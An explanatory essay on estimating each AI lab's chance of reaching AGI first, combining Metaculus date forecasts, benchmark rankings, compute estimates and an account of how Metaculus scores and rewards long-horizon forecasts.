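The latest public percentages for the first-AGI question are six months old, so anyone who wants a current figure has to estimate it. A simple method is to divide the future into periods and, for each one, multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that a given lab is first if it does. Adding up the results gives the lab's overall chance.

### One period at a time

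A forecaster can take four periods from Metaculus' October 2026 forecast on the AGI-date question, each with a 25% chance that AGI arrives in it.

The shares in the next table are invented. "Today's leader" has the best current model, the "rich rival" is slightly behind but can pay for decades of research, and "everyone else" covers all other organizations.

| | Before late March 2028 | Until November 2030 | Until October 2036 | Later | Overall, equal periods | Overall, AGI sooner |
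|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's leader | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | **25%** | **30%** |
| Rich rival | 25% | 30% | 35% | 30% | **30%** | **29%** |
| Everyone else | 35% | 40% | 45% | 60% | **45%** | **41%** |

If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the four periods, the total for today's leader is a quarter of its share in each period, or 10 + 7.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 25%. The last column is for a forecaster who expects AGI sooner and gives the periods 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The leader's total is then 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30%, which puts it ahead of the rich rival, although each lab's chance of being first within a given period hasn't changed.

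Each share is a lab's chance of being first if AGI arrives in that period. This can differ from the lab's chance of having the best model then. If AGI arrived in 2027, for instance, some lab would probably have found a method that worked far better than expected, and that lab might not be the current leader.

The dates themselves are unstable. These are the AGI-date forecasts from four saved copies:

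| Copy | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median date shifted later by three years during 2025, and most of that shift had reversed by October 2026. A forecaster who adjusted their dates to match either change would have changed every lab's total without learning anything about the labs.

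The choice of test matters at least as much. In the October copy, Metaculus's median date for the easier "weakly general" test was 3 September 2027, with a 75% chance by November 2029. If the first-AGI question used that test, the probabilities for the four periods would be roughly 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, and the probability for today's leader in the invented example would rise to 33%.

### Evidence for the early periods

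Model rankings are most useful for the first period. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic had also been first or tied for first on the index on 1 September, 9 September and 27 October.

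Another test reverses the order of the top two. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place, scored 10.9%. Both rankings favor Anthropic and OpenAI over Alphabet, but they don't settle whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead.

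They also go out of date quickly. Google's best model scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' index in late October, and three weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Kan and colleagues had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year and now write, "Clearly we were wrong." If a rival can close most of a lead in three weeks, that lead is weak evidence about 2028 and almost no evidence about 2036.

A lead could last longer if a lab's models did much of its research. Better models would then help build the next ones, and a small advantage could grow. Coding ability is a rough guide to which lab might benefit, because so much AI research consists of writing and running code. The coding results favor Anthropic. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 a software score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, although Astra was ahead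 overall. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra on its coding index.

But research also involves choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A lab's private models may also be better than the ones it sells, so public coding scores could make the wrong lab look ahead.

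Robotics matters only if the first-AGI question uses the test that requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. On Artificial Analysis' early robotics test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75, which slightly favors OpenAI. But the tasks are basic and the leading models can already do most of them, so a four-point difference is weak evidence of which company could get a robot to assemble the car. Alphabet's robotics program could still help it on the full test.

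### Evidence for the later periods

AI developers need vast numbers of chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
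| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates favor OpenAI and Alphabet, but the ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. They are also almost a year old. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, so the order could easily have changed since.

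A better argument for Alphabet is that it owns its computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If chips became scarce, Google could keep more of its own for DeepMind, while its rivals would have to outbid other customers.

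However, Epoch AI notes that Google's chips are split between DeepMind, the company's other products and outside cloud customers. Renting hasn't held back OpenAI and Anthropic so far. Epoch AI reports that both have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can't do that forever, because they would eventually be using most of the world's supply. Alphabet's ownership of its chips should therefore count for more in the periods after 2030 than in those before 2028.

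The Chinese labs are behind, but it is hard to say by how much. Most comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

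Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that had scored above GPT-6 Astra on an independent index in October, looked much weaker on a newer one. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Kimi scored 46, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. On the old version, open-weight models had trailed the leader by three points.

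The four-month lag favors the three big American companies over "Other" or any Chinese lab with its own option, because a lab that always stays four months behind never comes first. But the lag could shrink, and one failed project could set a leading company back by more than four months. The comparisons also exclude any Chinese model whose developer keeps it private.

Newcomers are the other main reason to give "Other" a substantial share. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will reach the front rank within two years of their founding. In June 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts from 41 people:

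| New leading labs before 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 49.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 32.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.9% |
| 6 or more | 5.4% |

The forecasters thought it about as likely as not that at least two new labs would join the leaders. That favors "Other", since a company founded in 2027 can't have been on the original list. xAI is a recent example of a fast rise. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and on 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored xAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's best model at the time equally, at 61 points each.

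But joining the leaders is much easier than beating them all to AGI. Two new labs with a 3% chance each would add only six percentage points to "Other". The first answer also covers both zero and one new lab, so the forecast doesn't give the chance of at least one. And the question stops at 2030, while half the probability in the AGI-date forecast falls after November of that year. A forecaster has to guess how many more labs will appear in that later period, and "Other" should probably get its largest share there.

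### How Metaculus scores the answer

Metaculus scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct option. The baseline score compares that probability with the equal split of 16.7% per option. If p is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm, Metaculus' formula for a six-option question is:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln(1/6)) / ln 6

For Alphabet's 33.1%, p is 0.331. The difference between the logarithms is 0.686, and dividing by ln 6, which is 1.792, gives 0.383, or a score of +38. For OpenAI's 21.6%, the difference is 0.259 and the score is +14. These are the scores that the June community prediction would get for a single moment, depending on the winner:

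| Winner | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 33.1% | +38 |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | +26 |
| OpenAI | 21.6% | +14 |
| "Other" | 10.5% | −26 |

A perfect forecast would score +100, but a forecaster who gave the winner 1% would score −157, and one who gave it the minimum of 0.1% would score −286. This makes it risky to give "Other" almost no probability just because no particular outsider comes to mind.

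Because the score is logarithmic, forecasters also maximize their expected score by entering the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the June figures and splits the 8.4% for the two unnamed options equally. If she enters those probabilities, her expected score is about +13. If she instead raises Alphabet to 60% and shrinks the rest in proportion, she scores 33 points more if Alphabet wins but 29 fewer if anyone else does. Since she thinks Alphabet has a two-in-three chance of losing, her expected score falls to about +5.

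Metaculus averages scores over time, so an early forecast counts for longer than a late one. A spot score uses only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. For the first-AGI question, Metaculus set that moment at 11 August 2025, four days after the question opened. Later forecasts and updates don't count toward the spot score, so anyone who joined after that moment can't get one.

### Points that may arrive in 2075

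The usual score gives forecasters little reason to update either. Metaculus averages it over the full period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting every day after an early resolution as zero. If AGI arrived on the median date of 8 November 2030, the first-AGI question would have run for about a tenth of its fifty years. Someone who had kept Alphabet at 33.1% since the opening day would get about +4 for an Alphabet win, instead of the +38 they would get if the averaging stopped at resolution.

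Without this rule, people could gain by exaggerating the chance of anything that can happen early and correcting their forecasts later. But the rule also makes even a perfect forecast of AGI in 2030 worth only about ten points.

Accuracy medals come even later. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* says that questions are grouped by their scheduled length and stay in their group even if they close early. Medals for the first-AGI question therefore belong to a period that can't end before the last day of 2075, about 50 years after the question opened.

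Metaculus awards medals for comments and for writing questions every year, so it can reward a useful comment about Anthropic decades before it rewards an accurate forecast about the company. Even so, the first-AGI question has attracted few comments. In June 2026, Metaculus showed 105 comments from 109 forecasters on a question about the top score on Artificial Analysis' index that August. Quick feedback probably explains part of the difference, but a number that changes every few weeks also gives people more to discuss.

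Weak rewards may lead forecasters to neglect the question, but they don't encourage lying, since an honest forecast still has the best expected score. A forecaster can enter something reasonable in two minutes and never update it, or copy the community prediction, which Metaculus says is better than most individual forecasts. Copying does little harm to the copier's score, but it means 98 forecasters may represent far fewer than 98 independent opinions.

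Some people will still forecast carefully, out of curiosity or because they want a public record of having been right. An employee or fan of one lab could also push up its percentage, since any penalty would be small and might be decades away.

### The record on questions about winners

The first-AGI question has no result to check, but forecasters have tried to predict winners in AI before. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) was about CASP15, the 2022 round of a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Alphabet's DeepMind had won the previous two rounds. The 127 forecasters gave an Alphabet company a 90% chance of winning, but the question resolved No. A wrong 90% forecast scores −232 on Metaculus' scale.

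DeepMind didn't enter in 2022, but its technology hadn't fallen behind, and many of the teams that did enter built on its published work. Something similar could happen with AGI if the strongest lab never arranged a Turing test or never said publicly what its system could do. A forecaster who considers only which lab has the best technology will miss this possibility.

The crowd was much less confident in the second case. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) was about a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles. Its 23 forecasters gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28% and Google 17%. "Another organization" won. The forecast was still reasonable, because with seven options, 28% on the winner would earn about +35 under Metaculus' formula. The result is also a reason to estimate "Other" carefully.

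These two cases can't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Even if both forecasts were perfectly calibrated, both favorites would still have a 7% chance of losing. It would take at least several dozen 90% forecasts to tell a crowd that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. The two questions also had different crowds on different sites, and surprising results are easier to remember than dull ones.

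A larger study of an earlier period, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), examined 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a guess that spread probability evenly over the possible range. But the average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort, despite cash prizes.

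Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. If they still underestimate benchmark progress, AGI may arrive sooner than they predict on the AGI-date question, which would help today's leading developers. But most of the questions behind these findings came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, and forecasters may have corrected the mistake since.

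Prieto also found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on questions with 25 to 100 of them, which is mildly reassuring for a question with 98. The study found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, but this is little help with a question that could stay open for fifty years. The forecasts it examined were also of quantities such as test scores, not of which company would come first.

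Forecasters can check their judgement on questions that will be answered sooner, such as which company will lead Artificial Analysis' index in six months. They can write down probabilities for the same six options, apply the same formula and repeat this with other contests. After thirty or forty results, they would know whether they tend to be too confident in the favorite, but not whether they are right about AGI.
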